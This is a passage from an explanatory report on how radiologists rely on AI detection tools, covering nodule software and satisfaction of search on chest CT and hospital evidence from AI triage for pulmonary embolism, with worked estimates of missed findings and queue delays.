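A false nodule mark on an area of pneumonia could help the radiologist by drawing attention to it. But the mark only prompts the radiologist to decide whether the spot is a nodule. A radiologist who is busy clearing false marks may correctly decide that it isn't and move on without reporting the pneumonia. One who accepts the mark makes a commission error, and the patient may get a follow-up scan in a few months instead of antibiotics.

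A consolidation can also hide a real nodule. Nodules normally show up white against dark, air-filled lung, but a consolidation largely removes that contrast, so both the tool and the radiologist may be unable to see the nodule. Doctors often repeat the imaging after treating pneumonia, partly to check for an underlying tumour, but they can only do this if someone has reported the consolidation. Missing the consolidation could therefore also delay a cancer diagnosis.

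Some nodule tools don't cover every type of nodule. AuntMinnie's *CAD may improve sensitivity of MDCT screening exams* describes an older CT tool that improved two readers' detection of solid nodules. Its developers had not designed it for ground-glass opacities, and in seven of 33 patients it did not mark one larger than 4 mm. Chest X-ray software often covers a wider range of findings but has gaps too. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* lists an enlarged heart, overinflated lungs and a hiatal hernia among the findings one product was not trained to detect.

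A model that can recognise many kinds of disease might still leave out a consolidation if its instructions mention only nodules. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes AI models that, when given a narrow task, omit findings they would otherwise report, and compares this to satisfaction of search in radiologists.

### Three ways for the radiologist to miss it

A consolidation that a nodule tool leaves unmarked is as visible as it would be without the tool. The tool can therefore do harm only by changing what the radiologist does, which could happen in three main ways.

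One possible cause of these misses is satisfaction of search, in which a radiologist who finds one abnormality, such as Ruth's nodule, becomes more likely to miss others. The software could make this more common by helping radiologists find more nodules.

Nodule software may also lead the radiologist to read the scan as a search for small round spots, because its marks, measurements and list of results all concern nodules. This form of inattentional blindness would make consolidation easier to miss, even on a scan with no nodules.

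The radiologist may also read "no nodules" as "normal". This is automation bias in the strictest sense, because the radiologist draws a conclusion that the output can't support. This mistake applies most directly to scans with no marks. Ruth's scan has a mark, but her radiologist could make a similar mistake by assuming that the rest of the scan is clear.

### Marked nodules and satisfaction of search

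Researchers at the University of Iowa have studied satisfaction of search in chest imaging for decades. In 2007, they tested whether nodule prompts could prevent it on chest X-rays. Sixteen readers saw 57 X-rays, about half with various real abnormalities, and a second version of each with a simulated nodule added. A white dot marked every added nodule and nothing else, so the prompts worked like a nodule detector that made no errors.

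Readers had instructions on the response sheet to accept or reject the marked spot and then continue describing other abnormal features. Even so, their ROC area for the other abnormalities fell from 0.68 without the added nodule to 0.65 with it, a statistically significant drop on a one-sided test.

The prompts helped readers report more of the added nodules than readers in an earlier experiment without prompts. Satisfaction of search persisted, and its size was not significantly different from that in the earlier experiment, so a perfect nodule tool didn't protect readers from missing other findings. Because each added nodule came with its own prompt, the experiment can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the nodule, and so it doesn't show that the tool caused those misses.

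In 2013, the Iowa researchers published two chest CT experiments that did not involve AI. In the first, 18 radiology trainees read 70 scans with and without simulated nodules. Half the scans showed other abnormalities, most of them subtle. For the second, they recruited 14 more trainees and replaced many of the scans with ones whose abnormalities were easier to see.

When the scans contained added nodules, the trainees missed more of the other abnormalities but raised fewer false alarms. Their ROC area didn't change. They also spent less time searching normal parts of the scan.

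### More misses with the same accuracy

Readers can miss more abnormalities without becoming less accurate, as the table illustrates with invented figures for a radiologist reading 100 scans with a consolidation and 100 without. The figures assume that the radiologist's level of suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups.

| Reading | Consolidations reported, of 100 | False alarms, of 100 | ROC area |
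|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reading | 80 | 10 | 0.93 |
| Stricter decision threshold | 68 | 5 | 0.93 |
| Poorer ability to tell them apart | 68 | 10 | 0.89 |

A stricter threshold and poorer accuracy each cause the same 12 extra misses, but only the stricter threshold also prevents some false alarms. Its net effect on patients depends on how common consolidation is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 have a consolidation, the stricter threshold causes about 6 more misses and 48 fewer false alarms. If a missed consolidation does more than eight times as much harm as a false alarm, patients are worse off overall, even though the area under the ROC curve is unchanged.

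A shorter search can look much like a stricter threshold. Suppose a radiologist usually reports 50 of 100 subtle abnormalities and raises 10 false alarms on 100 normal scans. If the radiologist skips a tenth of the lung at random, these figures fall to about 45 and 9, because a skipped area produces neither hits nor false alarms. A rough ROC area calculated from only those two figures falls from 0.70 to 0.68. An experiment with 14 or 18 readers could easily miss a change that small.

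The shorter search times in the CT experiments suggest that some of the trainees' misses came from looking less. The Iowa researchers describe this as visual neglect caused by the added nodules. If so, asking radiologists to lower their threshold for reporting wouldn't help much, since they can't report an abnormality they never looked at.

### The experiment that found no cost

The most relevant experiment for nodule software on CT found no harm. In *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (2013), Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues, also from Iowa, had 15 radiology trainees read 51 chest CTs, 24 of them with subtle nodules. The trainees read versions of the scans with and without other abnormalities, in mixed order. They later reread the versions with other abnormalities, this time with simulated nodule prompts.

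With the prompts, the trainees were much more accurate at finding nodules. They also found the other abnormalities faster, without becoming less accurate. Schartz and colleagues also found no satisfaction of search in the opposite direction, since other abnormalities didn't make the trainees less accurate at finding nodules. They suggest that the trainees may already have been too poor at finding nodules for other abnormalities to make them noticeably worse.

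In a separate session, the trainees read only scans without the other abnormalities, and their accuracy for nodules also improved substantially. They evidently found more nodules when they could concentrate on them. This is some reason to expect the software to help with other findings too, because radiologists may have more attention left for the rest of the scan if the software takes over part of a demanding search.

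These results don't necessarily contradict the other Iowa experiments, because they tested different things. In the 2007 X-ray experiment and the CT experiments without AI, the researchers compared images with an added nodule to images without one. Schartz and colleagues compared readings with and without prompts, with the nodules present both times. A nodule could distract a radiologist from other findings even if marking it adds little further distraction.

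A rough calculation suggests that ordinary satisfaction of search is unlikely to make a nodule tool very harmful. Suppose 100 patients have both a nodule and a consolidation, and a radiologist has an 85% chance of finding the consolidation if they find the nodule and a 90% chance if they miss it. If the radiologist finds 75 of the nodules without software, they find about 86.3 of the consolidations. If software raises the number of nodules found to 90, they find 85.5 of the consolidations, which is less than one extra miss per 100 patients. A large effect would have to come from the radiologist concentrating on nodules or trusting the absence of marks.

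The result also warrants caution. Schartz and colleagues measured accuracy with ROC analysis, which doesn't detect a shift to a stricter threshold. In the other Iowa CT study, the ROC area also stayed the same while misses increased. The trainees who used the prompts had already seen the scans, which may have made them faster and offset some loss of attention. With 15 readers and 51 scans, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

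Despite these weaknesses, this study is better evidence about a nodule tool on CT than the X-ray experiment, because it used CT scans and compared the same readers with and without prompts. The tool didn't seem to make them miss other findings, and anyone who claims that nodule software has that effect on CT has to explain this result.

### When radiologists look only for nodules

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe published *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, an experiment in which 24 radiologists looked for nodules in a series of chest CTs. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists didn't see it.

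*Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that the radiologists read five scans with about ten nodules in each, and that the gorilla faded in and out over five slices, close to a nodule. The 20 radiologists who missed it spent an average of 5.8 seconds viewing those slices. Twelve of them looked directly at it, so for at least those 12, the failure wasn't a search error.

Radiologists might be less likely to miss a real disease than a gorilla in a scan, which they have no medical need to find. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists train to detect incidental findings and may have specific search strategies for them.

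In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) tested this with a real patient's scan. They asked 50 radiologists, half of them still in training, to mark every nodule of at least 3 mm on a series of chest CTs. The last scan showed 11 nodules, a breast mass 9.1 cm across and enlarged lymph nodes. The mass was visible on 17 of the 66 slices.

After the last scan, 33 of the 50 radiologists (66%) said there were no signs of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) said there were no signs of enlarged lymph nodes. Slightly more than 33 may have missed the breast mass. Two of the 17 who reported signs of breast cancer had just said they noticed no other medically relevant findings, so the direct question may have prompted them.

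Neither experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who would miss the mass, and chest specialists did no better than the others. Radiologists who missed it looked at it for about half a second on average, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who noticed it. Williams and colleagues consider the evidence for this difference weak, and the second group may have looked longer because they had already noticed the mass.

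They then showed the scan to 30 other radiologists and asked them to pick out the abnormalities from a list. Only one (3%) missed the breast mass, and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. This shows that both were easy to see, but comparing the two groups exaggerates the effect of the nodule task, because the list named both findings and a radiologist writing an ordinary report gets no such reminder. The share who would miss the mass in ordinary work is probably between 3% and 66%.

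The list also included pneumonia, and only 16 of the 30 radiologists said there were no signs of it. Williams and colleagues had not chosen the scan to show pneumonia, and they don't say whether the patient had it. Experts can evidently disagree far more about such findings than about a 9 cm mass, and this will matter for any experiment on consolidation.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) questions whether studies like this measure inattentional blindness alone. The term applies only to something unexpected, and radiologists know they are supposed to watch for incidental findings. The scan also contained two extra findings, so noticing one might have made a radiologist look for the other, or stop looking. These objections matter for explaining why radiologists miss findings, but they don't change the consequences for patients.

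Another experiment that Hults and colleagues review gave less worrying results. Radiologists read abdominal CTs after learning that the patients were either liver donors or kidney donors. They searched the organ in question more thoroughly but found about as many abnormalities in the other organ. They performed poorly in both, finding only 44% of the abnormalities on average.

In everyday work, radiologists also seem to miss small breast lesions more often than large ones. In *Identifying radiologically significant incidental breast lesions*, the lesions that radiologists had missed on chest CTs averaged 1.4 cm, while those they had reported averaged 3.0 cm. Radiology Business' *AI detects twice as many incidental lesions as radiologists* adds that breast tissue can hide even large lesions on CT, and that radiologists may miss breast lesions because they lie at the edge of the scan.

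A consolidation should be easier to notice than the gorilla or the breast mass. It is in the lung, where a radiologist looking for nodules is searching. Williams and colleagues think the breast mass went unnoticed more often than the lymph nodes because it lay outside the chest wall. A consolidation is also white, like a nodule, whereas the gorilla was dark. In laboratory experiments that Hults and colleagues describe, people were more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembled the ones they were following.

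The radiologists in both nodule experiments were also told to look for nodules and did not have to write a full report, whereas radiologists using nodule software still have to write one. The 66% figure shows the effect that a nodule-only task can have. It would apply to nodule software only if the software led radiologists to treat a full report as a nodule search.

### Whether an aid can narrow attention

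Some of the closest evidence on this question comes from surgery, where augmented reality displays lay computer graphics over the surgeon's view, much as a detection tool draws boxes on a scan. In an experiment reviewed by Hults and colleagues, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a patient's head. Some used an ordinary display, and others used one that outlined nearby structures, such as arteries. The researchers had left a screw in the model and put an optic nerve in a dangerous place.

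Of the 17 participants with the ordinary display, 12 noticed at least one of these problems, compared with only 1 of the 15 who had the outlines, although the outline group steered more accurately. In another experiment, 9 of 10 people without image guidance noticed a stray surgical clip, but only 14 of the 40 people with one of four kinds of guidance did.

But in a third experiment, where surgeons watched a video of an operation, about a quarter noticed a swab at the edge of the picture whether or not there was an overlay. The researchers suggested that the earlier participants had missed more because they also had to handle the guidance equipment. Only 8% of the participants who had to count instrument movements noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who just watched.

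If workload is the main cause, nodule software could lead radiologists to miss either more or fewer findings of other kinds. It reduces the work of searching for nodules but adds the work of checking marks. A tool with one or two accurate marks per scan might leave a radiologist more attention for consolidation, while one with eight false marks might leave less. These experiments involved surgery and a different kind of display, so they can't show which effect is larger in chest CT.

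### Reading "no nodules" as "normal"

Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give an invented example from breast screening. During a busy session, a radiologist sees that the AI has marked nothing on a mammogram, quickly signs it off as negative and misses a small tumour. The absence of marks was at least some evidence against the disease, because the software looks for breast cancer, but an empty result from a nodule tool is almost no evidence about consolidation.

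When a nodule tool marks nothing on a scan, the chance of a consolidation falls only slightly. Suppose one in ten patients has a consolidation, and the tool sometimes mistakes part of it for a nodule. The tool marks nothing on 60% of scans with a consolidation and 70% of scans without one. The likelihood ratio of an empty result is therefore 60% divided by 70%, or 0.86, which by Bayes' theorem lowers the chance of a consolidation from 10% to 8.7%. A radiologist who took the result to mean "normal" might behave as if the ratio were 0.1 and the chance had fallen to 1.1%.

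Few radiologists would defend that reasoning, but they might act on it without thinking, by scrolling faster through a scan that appears to have been cleared. The chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, in which a "Normal" label led radiologists to miss obvious cancers, shows that a summary label can influence reading in this way. However, "no nodules detected" is a narrower statement than "Normal", which covered the whole image.

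The way a hospital organises its work can also cause this confusion. Sourlos and colleagues describe using AI as a prescreener and call the scans without nodules "normal", so any other findings on those scans are also labelled normal.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether current nodule software changes how often radiologists find consolidation, or any other non-target finding, on chest CT. The claim that it makes them miss more of these findings is plausible.

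Recent studies of nodule software measure outcomes other than missed non-nodule findings. *AI support enhances lung nodule detection* reports how well radiologists found and located nodules on several hundred CTs. The randomised trial in Seoul, described by Radiology Business, mainly reported reading times and nodule detection.

According to AuntMinnie, researchers at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam compared radiologists' reporting times in the year before and the year after the hospital introduced a commercial tool. *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* (Hall, 2026) reports that the median time fell by more than three minutes, or nearly 15%. Some of the time saved may come from faster measurement of nodules, which would be harmless, and some may come from a shorter search of the rest of the scan. Reporting times alone can't distinguish the two.

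Similar doubts have come up with chest X-rays. In a study of structured reporting, radiologists used a template with no free-text section for findings such as bone or soft tissue abnormalities. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) acknowledges that the radiologists may have been faster partly because they concentrated on the items in the template.

A good experiment would use everyday hospital scans and the real output of a commercial tool. Radiologists would write full reports without knowing that the researchers were interested in consolidation. Each would read every scan with and without the software, at least a month apart, and half would use the software first. A panel of chest radiologists who hadn't seen the software's output would decide which scans showed a consolidation, using later scans and the patients' records. The near-even split over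 pneumonia in the study by Williams and colleagues suggests that a single expert wouldn't be enough.

The scans should include some with both a consolidation and a marked nodule, and some with a consolidation but no marks. The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Effect of the software when a nodule is marked | Effect when nothing is marked |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of search | More missed consolidations | No change |
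| Attention set on nodules | More missed consolidations | More missed consolidations |
| "No nodules" read as "normal" | Little or no change | More missed consolidations |

If misses rose only on the unmarked scans, for example, it would suggest that radiologists were taking the absence of nodule marks as a sign that the scan was clear of other findings too. Several causes acting together could be hard to separate, so another group should read without software but list all the nodules before anything else, to show how much a focus on nodules matters when there is no output to trust. The experiment would also need scans without consolidation, to count false alarms and distinguish a stricter threshold for reporting consolidation from poorer accuracy in detecting it. Eye tracking could show whether radiologists looked at the consolidations they missed.

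Suppose that radiologists find 90% of consolidations without the software and 85% with it, because for every 100 consolidations they miss 10 that they had found without it and find 5 that they had missed. Researchers would then need about 470 pairs of readings, each with one reading with the software and one without, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Twenty radiologists who each read 24 scans of each of the two kinds would provide 480 pairs per kind. In practice, researchers would need more pairs because readings of the same scan tend to resemble one another.

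Hospitals could get a first answer with less work from scans they already have. The study of missed breast lesions used one algorithm to find suspected lesions on chest CTs and another to check whether the reports mentioned them. Radiologists then reviewed only selected images, 97.3% fewer than for a full second reading. A hospital that has introduced nodule software could use the same method to search for unreported consolidation in scans from the year before and the year after the change. It would need to compare the same seasons and similar patients, because a bad flu season could change the number of consolidations far more than any software would.

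## Pulmonary embolism triage: reliance measured in hospitals

Hospitals that use AI to triage scans for pulmonary embolism have published records of how radiologists respond to it in everyday work with tens of thousands of patients. Most of this evidence comes from CTPA, a form of chest CT, so it applies more directly to chest CT reading than results from mammograms or chest X-rays. But because hospital records seldom include an independent check of whether a clot was present, it is hard to tell justified trust in the AI from automation bias.

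### How a place in the queue can act as a diagnosis

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses the largest set of records, which covers 12 years at a US health system. When the health system's AI tool detects a clot, the scan moves to the top of the reading queue and a bright orange alert shows the key slice, with a heat map over the suspicious area. When the tool detects nothing, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey indicator.

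When AI is used for triage, a scan's place in the queue depends on whether the software flagged a suspected clot, as well as on when the scan arrived and how urgently another doctor wanted the result. Radiologists therefore expect to find a clot in the scan at the top and expect unflagged scans to be clear. These expectations are reasonable unless they lead the radiologist to cut the search short.

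If the software missed a small clot on Ruth's CTPA, her scan would wait behind the flagged ones, and the radiologist who opened it would have less reason to expect a clot. A grey indicator or a missing flag also may not mean that the software found the scan negative. In this health system, 14% of the scans done after the rollout had no AI result in the data.

AI alerts can also affect people outside the reading room. *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Pulmonary Embolism Response Team (AIPERT)* describes a hospital network where the alerts went to the specialist team that treats severe clots. The number of patients transferred with a pulmonary embolism rose from 36 before the tool was introduced to 72 in its first year and 75 in its second. Catheter procedures to remove clots rose from 10 to 18 and then 28. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes may have contributed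 to these increases. The extra treatment may also have been appropriate.

### How long unflagged scans wait

When one scan moves up the queue, others wait longer. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the FDA modelled a queue in which radiologists read every flagged scan before any unflagged one. They found that triage saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments, since quiet departments have few scans waiting.

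Another FDA team, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, extended the model to several tools and several diseases. For one radiologist who always finishes the scan in hand, the average waits are:

wait without AI = R / (1 − b)

wait if flagged = R / (1 − f)

wait if unflagged = R / ((1 − f) × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of the radiologist's time spent reading, f is the share spent reading flagged scans, and R is the average time left on the current scan when a new one arrives. If the radiologist is busy 80% of the time and takes 15 minutes per scan on average, R is 12 minutes under the model's assumed variation in reading times.

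| Share of scans flagged | Average wait if flagged | Average wait if unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (no AI) | – | 60 minutes |
| 10% | 13 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 40% | 18 minutes | 88 minutes |

The average wait over all patients stays at 60 minutes, because changing the order of scans doesn't change the amount of work. If the tool flags one scan in ten, a patient whose clot it misses waits only 5 minutes longer than without AI. If four scans in ten are flagged, because a department runs several tools or one with many false alarms, the extra wait is 28 minutes.

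Mastrianni and colleagues also simulated a queue of brain scans. When one AI tool looked for blocked arteries and another for one type of bleed, patients with a different type of bleed waited considerably longer than without AI. In a simpler version with only the blocked-artery tool, lowering the tool's cut-off raised more false alarms and increased the average delay for patients with a bleed to about 50 minutes. Mastrianni and colleagues say no earlier work had quantified such delays. The 50-minute figure wouldn't apply to chest CT, but a patient with a torn aorta could be delayed in the same way if the only tool in use looked for clots.

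Hospital data on unflagged scans are scarce, but Batra, Xi and Peshock (2023) report some in *Artificial Intelligence Reduces Turnaround Time For Interpretation of CT Angiograms*. At their university hospital, routine CTPA scans waited an average of 59 minutes before the AI tool was introduced. Afterwards, flagged routine scans waited 13 minutes and unflagged ones 68. The close match with the second row of the table is partly coincidental, since a real hospital has more than one radiologist and several levels of urgency. The 9-minute increase for unflagged scans is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the later figure runs from 47 to 97 minutes.

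Studies disagree about how much time triage saves. In the published version of the Batra study, the wait for scans with a clot fell from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes, according to Medical Xpress (2023). *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) cites an earlier study by Schmuelling and colleagues in which reports on scans with a clot came only 7 minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A Yale study of 484 emergency patients found no significant change in reporting time, time to treatment or length of stay, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026).

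In the health system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, 99.7% of alerts for the median radiologist arrived after the scan was open, too late to move it up the queue. The product was officially a triage tool, but in practice it gave a second opinion during the reading. The results therefore reflect how radiologists respond to alerts much more than how they respond to queue order.

### Five years of flags in one health system

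The data cover 117,063 CTPA scans from 2012 to 2024, with reports signed by 389 radiologists. The eight sites started using the tool at different times between August 2019 and July 2022, starting with the three largest. On average, a radiologist's reports agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also counted by scan, so radiologists who read more scans have more weight in the results. The table gives these results per 1,000 scans.

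| AI result | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 89 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 878 |

The researchers conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones, based on the gap between the two agreement rates. But a gap like this would appear even if radiologists never saw the AI output, because only about one scan in ten shows a clot. A radiologist whose answers were unrelated to the AI's would still agree with about 90% of its negative results and only about 10% of its positive ones.

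Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot. The AI and the radiologist each detect 90% of the clots and raise a false alarm on 1% of the other scans. Each works without the other's results, and their errors are independent. The AI flags 99 scans, and the radiologist reports a clot on 81 of them, or 82%. Of the 901 unflagged scans, the radiologist calls 883 negative, or 98%. This hypothetical radiologist doesn't rely on the AI, but agrees with it almost exactly as often as the real radiologists agreed with their software.

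High agreement on negative results therefore neither shows automation bias nor rules it out. If a radiologist missed half of the 16 clots per 1,000 scans that the AI didn't flag, agreement on negatives would rise only from 98.2% to 99.1%, which on its own might be mistaken for an improvement.

The share of patients who died within 30 days of their first scan rose from 4.34% before the tool was introduced to 5.13% afterwards. The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged, but the rise is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI may not have caused it, though, because the later period included most of the COVID-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. A simple comparison of the two periods therefore can't show whether the tool was harmful or safe.

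### Learning or automation bias

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or may have become too willing to accept them. They add that hospitals may encourage agreement to reduce missed diagnoses and liability.

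A fall in the rejection rate alone isn't enough to tell learning from bias. For example, radiologists might receive 100 flags, 85 of them correct, and at first reject 15 correct and 15 false ones. If they learned to tell the two apart, their rejection rate might fall to 12% because they rejected 12 false flags and no correct ones, leaving 3 false diagnoses. If they simply became more agreeable, the rate might also fall to 12%, but with 6 of each rejected, leaving 9 false diagnoses and 6 missed clots.

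Under either explanation, radiologists should have reported more clots after the first year. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans on average, so accepting 88% of flags instead of 70% would add nearly 2 diagnoses per 100 scans if nothing else changed. But the researchers saw no discernible change in the share of scans reported as positive, which was about 10% before and after the rollout.

Monthly figures varied between 7% and 14%, so a rise of two percentage points could be hard to see on a graph. But if there was no rise, the software may have raised fewer false alarms over time, and radiologists could then have rejected fewer flags without changing their behaviour. The researchers say the interface improved and the core function stayed the same, but a modest update to the algorithm or a change in the patients could have reduced false alarms. A count of flags for each year would help test this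 explanation.

The average rate at which radiologists reported clots on unflagged scans stayed at 2–3% for five years. It would have fallen if they had come to rely too much on the absence of a flag. The median radiologist's rate did fall, however, so some radiologists may have become more dependent while others compensated. Radiologists may also have relied too heavily on the absence of a flag from the start, in which case the rate would have been low but steady.

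Follow-up scans show what happened after some disagreements between radiologists and the AI. Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another CTPA within 30 days. The published percentages imply that for 26 of them, the radiologist had rejected an AI flag on the first scan. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI both reported a clot in 8 of these 26 and no clot in 17. Some of the 8 may already have had a clot at the first scan, and accepting the flag would have helped them. Others may have developed one later. Doctors also tend to rescan patients they are still worried about, so these 26 don't represent everyone whose flag a radiologist rejected.

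The same data include 48 patients in whom the radiologist had reported a clot on the first scan without a flag from the AI. In 54% of them, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on the second scan. Blood-thinning drugs can clear a clot within weeks, so a negative second scan does not show that the radiologist was wrong to overrule the software. Even when both had reported a clot on the first scan, both reported one again on only 36% of second scans.

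Radiologists who accept flags without thinking would presumably spend little time on the evidence. The system recorded how often each radiologist moved the mouse over the alert's key image, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used this measure to divide the radiologists into four groups.

| Share of alerts the radiologist hovered over | Positive flags accepted |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
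| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

The researchers suggest that the first group ignored the alerts and relied on their own judgement, while the last group examined them closely enough to find faults. The radiologists who looked least did not accept the most flags, which is some evidence against blind acceptance. But hovering is a poor measure of attention, because a radiologist can ignore the preview and study the same artery on the full scan. The cause may also run the other way, with radiologists looking at the preview because they already doubt the flag.

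The five-society statement quoted earlier suggests that fatigue makes automation bias worse. Radiologists rejected slightly fewer flags at night (15.4%) than during the day (18.5%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Years of experience made no clear difference. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, but this could be a chance result of comparing many groups.

Individual radiologists varied widely. Some accepted nearly every flag and others rejected half, although the small number of flags per radiologist exaggerates the spread. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected no flags, but this could happen without complete deference because many radiologists signed only a few of these reports a month. A radiologist who sees five flags in a year and has a 13% chance of rejecting each one has an even chance of rejecting none.

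The records therefore show that radiologists came to agree with the software more often, but not whether they were right to. To find out, experts would have to reread flagged scans from the first year and later years without knowing the AI result or the original report. The share of accepted flags that were false would stay the same if radiologists were learning, and rise if automation bias was growing.

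### Emboli that nobody found

A 2026 study from Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, covers 32,501 CTPA scans processed by Aidoc's software. The radiologists who wrote the reports could see the AI results. Where a report and the software disagreed, thoracic radiologists decided which was right.

They confirmed 483 emboli that only the radiologist had found and 26 that only the AI had found. Adding the 2,717 that both had found gives 3,226 positive scans. The other counts in the table follow from the percentages in Iversen (2026), *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*.

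| Result | Scans | What the experts found |
|---|---|---|
| Both reported an embolism | 2,717 | Not reviewed |
| Only the radiologist reported one | 538 | 483 real, 55 not |
| Only the AI reported one | 181 | 26 real, 155 not |
| Neither reported one | 29,065 | Not reviewed |

The table's results on commission errors are encouraging. The radiologists rejected 181 flags, and the experts agreed with them on 155. The radiologists also found 483 emboli without the software's help, 15% of the total, so they kept searching when there was no flag.

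Iversen reports that Goldberg-Stein, one of the researchers, puts the sensitivity of radiologists using the AI at 99.2%, or 3,200 of the 3,226 known emboli. But this study, like the nodule study at Massachusetts General Hospital, could not detect findings that both the radiologist and the AI missed. Any such embolism is on one of the 29,065 scans that nobody reviewed, and the study counts that scan as a correct negative.

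It is possible to estimate the number of hidden emboli by assuming that the radiologists' misses had nothing to do with the AI's. Of the 2,743 emboli that the AI flagged, the radiologists missed 26, or about 1%. If they also missed 1% of the ones it didn't flag, the number that both missed would be:

483 × 26 / 2,717 ≈ 5

This estimate is almost certainly too low, because the same clots tend to be hard for both the software and the radiologist. Reliance on the software makes the underestimate worse. The radiologists missed only 1% of flagged emboli partly because the flags drew attention to them. When an embolism isn't flagged, the radiologist lacks that help and may be reassured by the missing flag. The next table shows how the result changes if radiologists miss more of the unflagged emboli.

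| Share of unflagged emboli missed | Emboli missed by both | Radiologists' true sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (same as flagged emboli) | 5 | 99.0% |
| 5% | 25 | 98.4% |
| 10% | 54 | 97.6% |
| 30% | 207 | 93.2% |

The study's results are compatible with every row. Even in the last row, the overall figure looks respectable, although almost a third of the patients whose embolism the software missed would have gone home with a negative report.

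The estimate also depends on how the experts judge doubtful cases. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (Carey, 2024) reports an earlier analysis of the same 32,501 scans, in which experts sided with the AI much more often. The AI alone correctly identified 3% of the 3,137 positive scans, or about 94, compared with 26 in the final study. The radiologist alone identified 12.5%. With these figures, the same formula gives about 14 hidden emboli instead of 5.

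Some other studies looked for misses more directly. In a set of more than 1,200 CTPA scans, a different program found 76% of the emboli that the reporting radiologists had first missed, according to Health Imaging's *Commercially available AI tool detects 76% of PE that rads initially missed*. If the same rate held at Northwell, the 26 emboli that only the AI found would be about three-quarters of those the radiologists missed, and both the radiologists and the AI would have missed about 8 more.

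*External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* compared every result with a reference standard at three centres. Radiologists alone missed 17 emboli, the AI alone missed 7, and the two combined missed 2. This suggests that AI and radiologists often miss different emboli, so using both can help. It doesn't show how often a missing AI flag leads a radiologist to overlook an embolism they would otherwise have found.

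Rereading the unflagged scans would reveal the hidden emboli, but it takes a lot of work. If Northwell had 54 of them, experts would have to read about 540 of the 29,065 scans, on average, to find one. *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification* describes a planned study that could avoid part of this problem. Experts will reread a sample of both positive and negative scans, and the researchers will also run the AI on scans from the year before the hospital introduced it. The researchers could then compare how often radiologists found emboli that the software missed, before and after radiologists could see its results. If radiologists found a smaller share of these emboli afterward, that would be strong evidence that the tool caused omission errors.

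### How often wrong output misled residents

A resident, a doctor still training in radiology, is often the first to read the scan when an embolism is suspected at night. In *Commercial artificial intelligence–assisted performance and interpretation time of first-on-call radiology residents* (April 2026), Song, Wang and colleagues tested six residents on 196 emergency CTPA scans from three Chinese hospitals. Senior radiologists had independently marked every clot, finding 243 in 55 of the patients. The residents read the scans first alone and then, at least eight weeks later, with software that outlined suspected clots.

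With the software, the residents found 95% of the clots, up from 75%. The miss rate fell from 31.7% to 4.8% among the four junior residents and from 8.8% to 3.3% among the two senior residents. The AI session always came second, so practice may account for part of the improvement. One author works for the software's manufacturer.

Song and colleagues also counted how often the AI output led a resident to change a correct answer to a wrong one, and they describe the rates as low. Residents found a clot alone and then missed it with the AI in 1.6% of the 1,458 clot readings (243 clots and six readers), or about 23 readings. They raised a new false alarm with the AI in 2.8% of the 846 readings of the 141 patients without an embolism, or about 24 readings.

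As in the pathology experiment, the reversal rate depends on the denominator. The AI can mislead a reader into missing a clot only when it misses that clot itself. Working alone, it missed about 6%, or roughly 14 of the 243. The six residents therefore made about 84 readings in which it could mislead them this way. If all 23 reversals came from those readings, the AI misled the residents in more than a quarter of them.

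The true effect may be larger still, because residents could drop only the clots they had already found. Most of the 84 clots that the AI missed were small, and residents working without help found 62% of the smallest quarter of all clots. At that rate, they would have found about 52 of the 84 on their own, then dropped 23 of those 52, or 44%, after seeing the AI's results. This estimate is rough, and some of the reversals would have occurred on any second reading. Still, a rate of 1.6% is compatible with the AI strongly influencing how residents read the few clots it misses.

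The software still helped residents much more than it hindered them. It led them to miss about 23 clots they had found without it, but the share of clots they found rose by an average of 20 percentage points, or roughly 290 more of the 1,458 overall.

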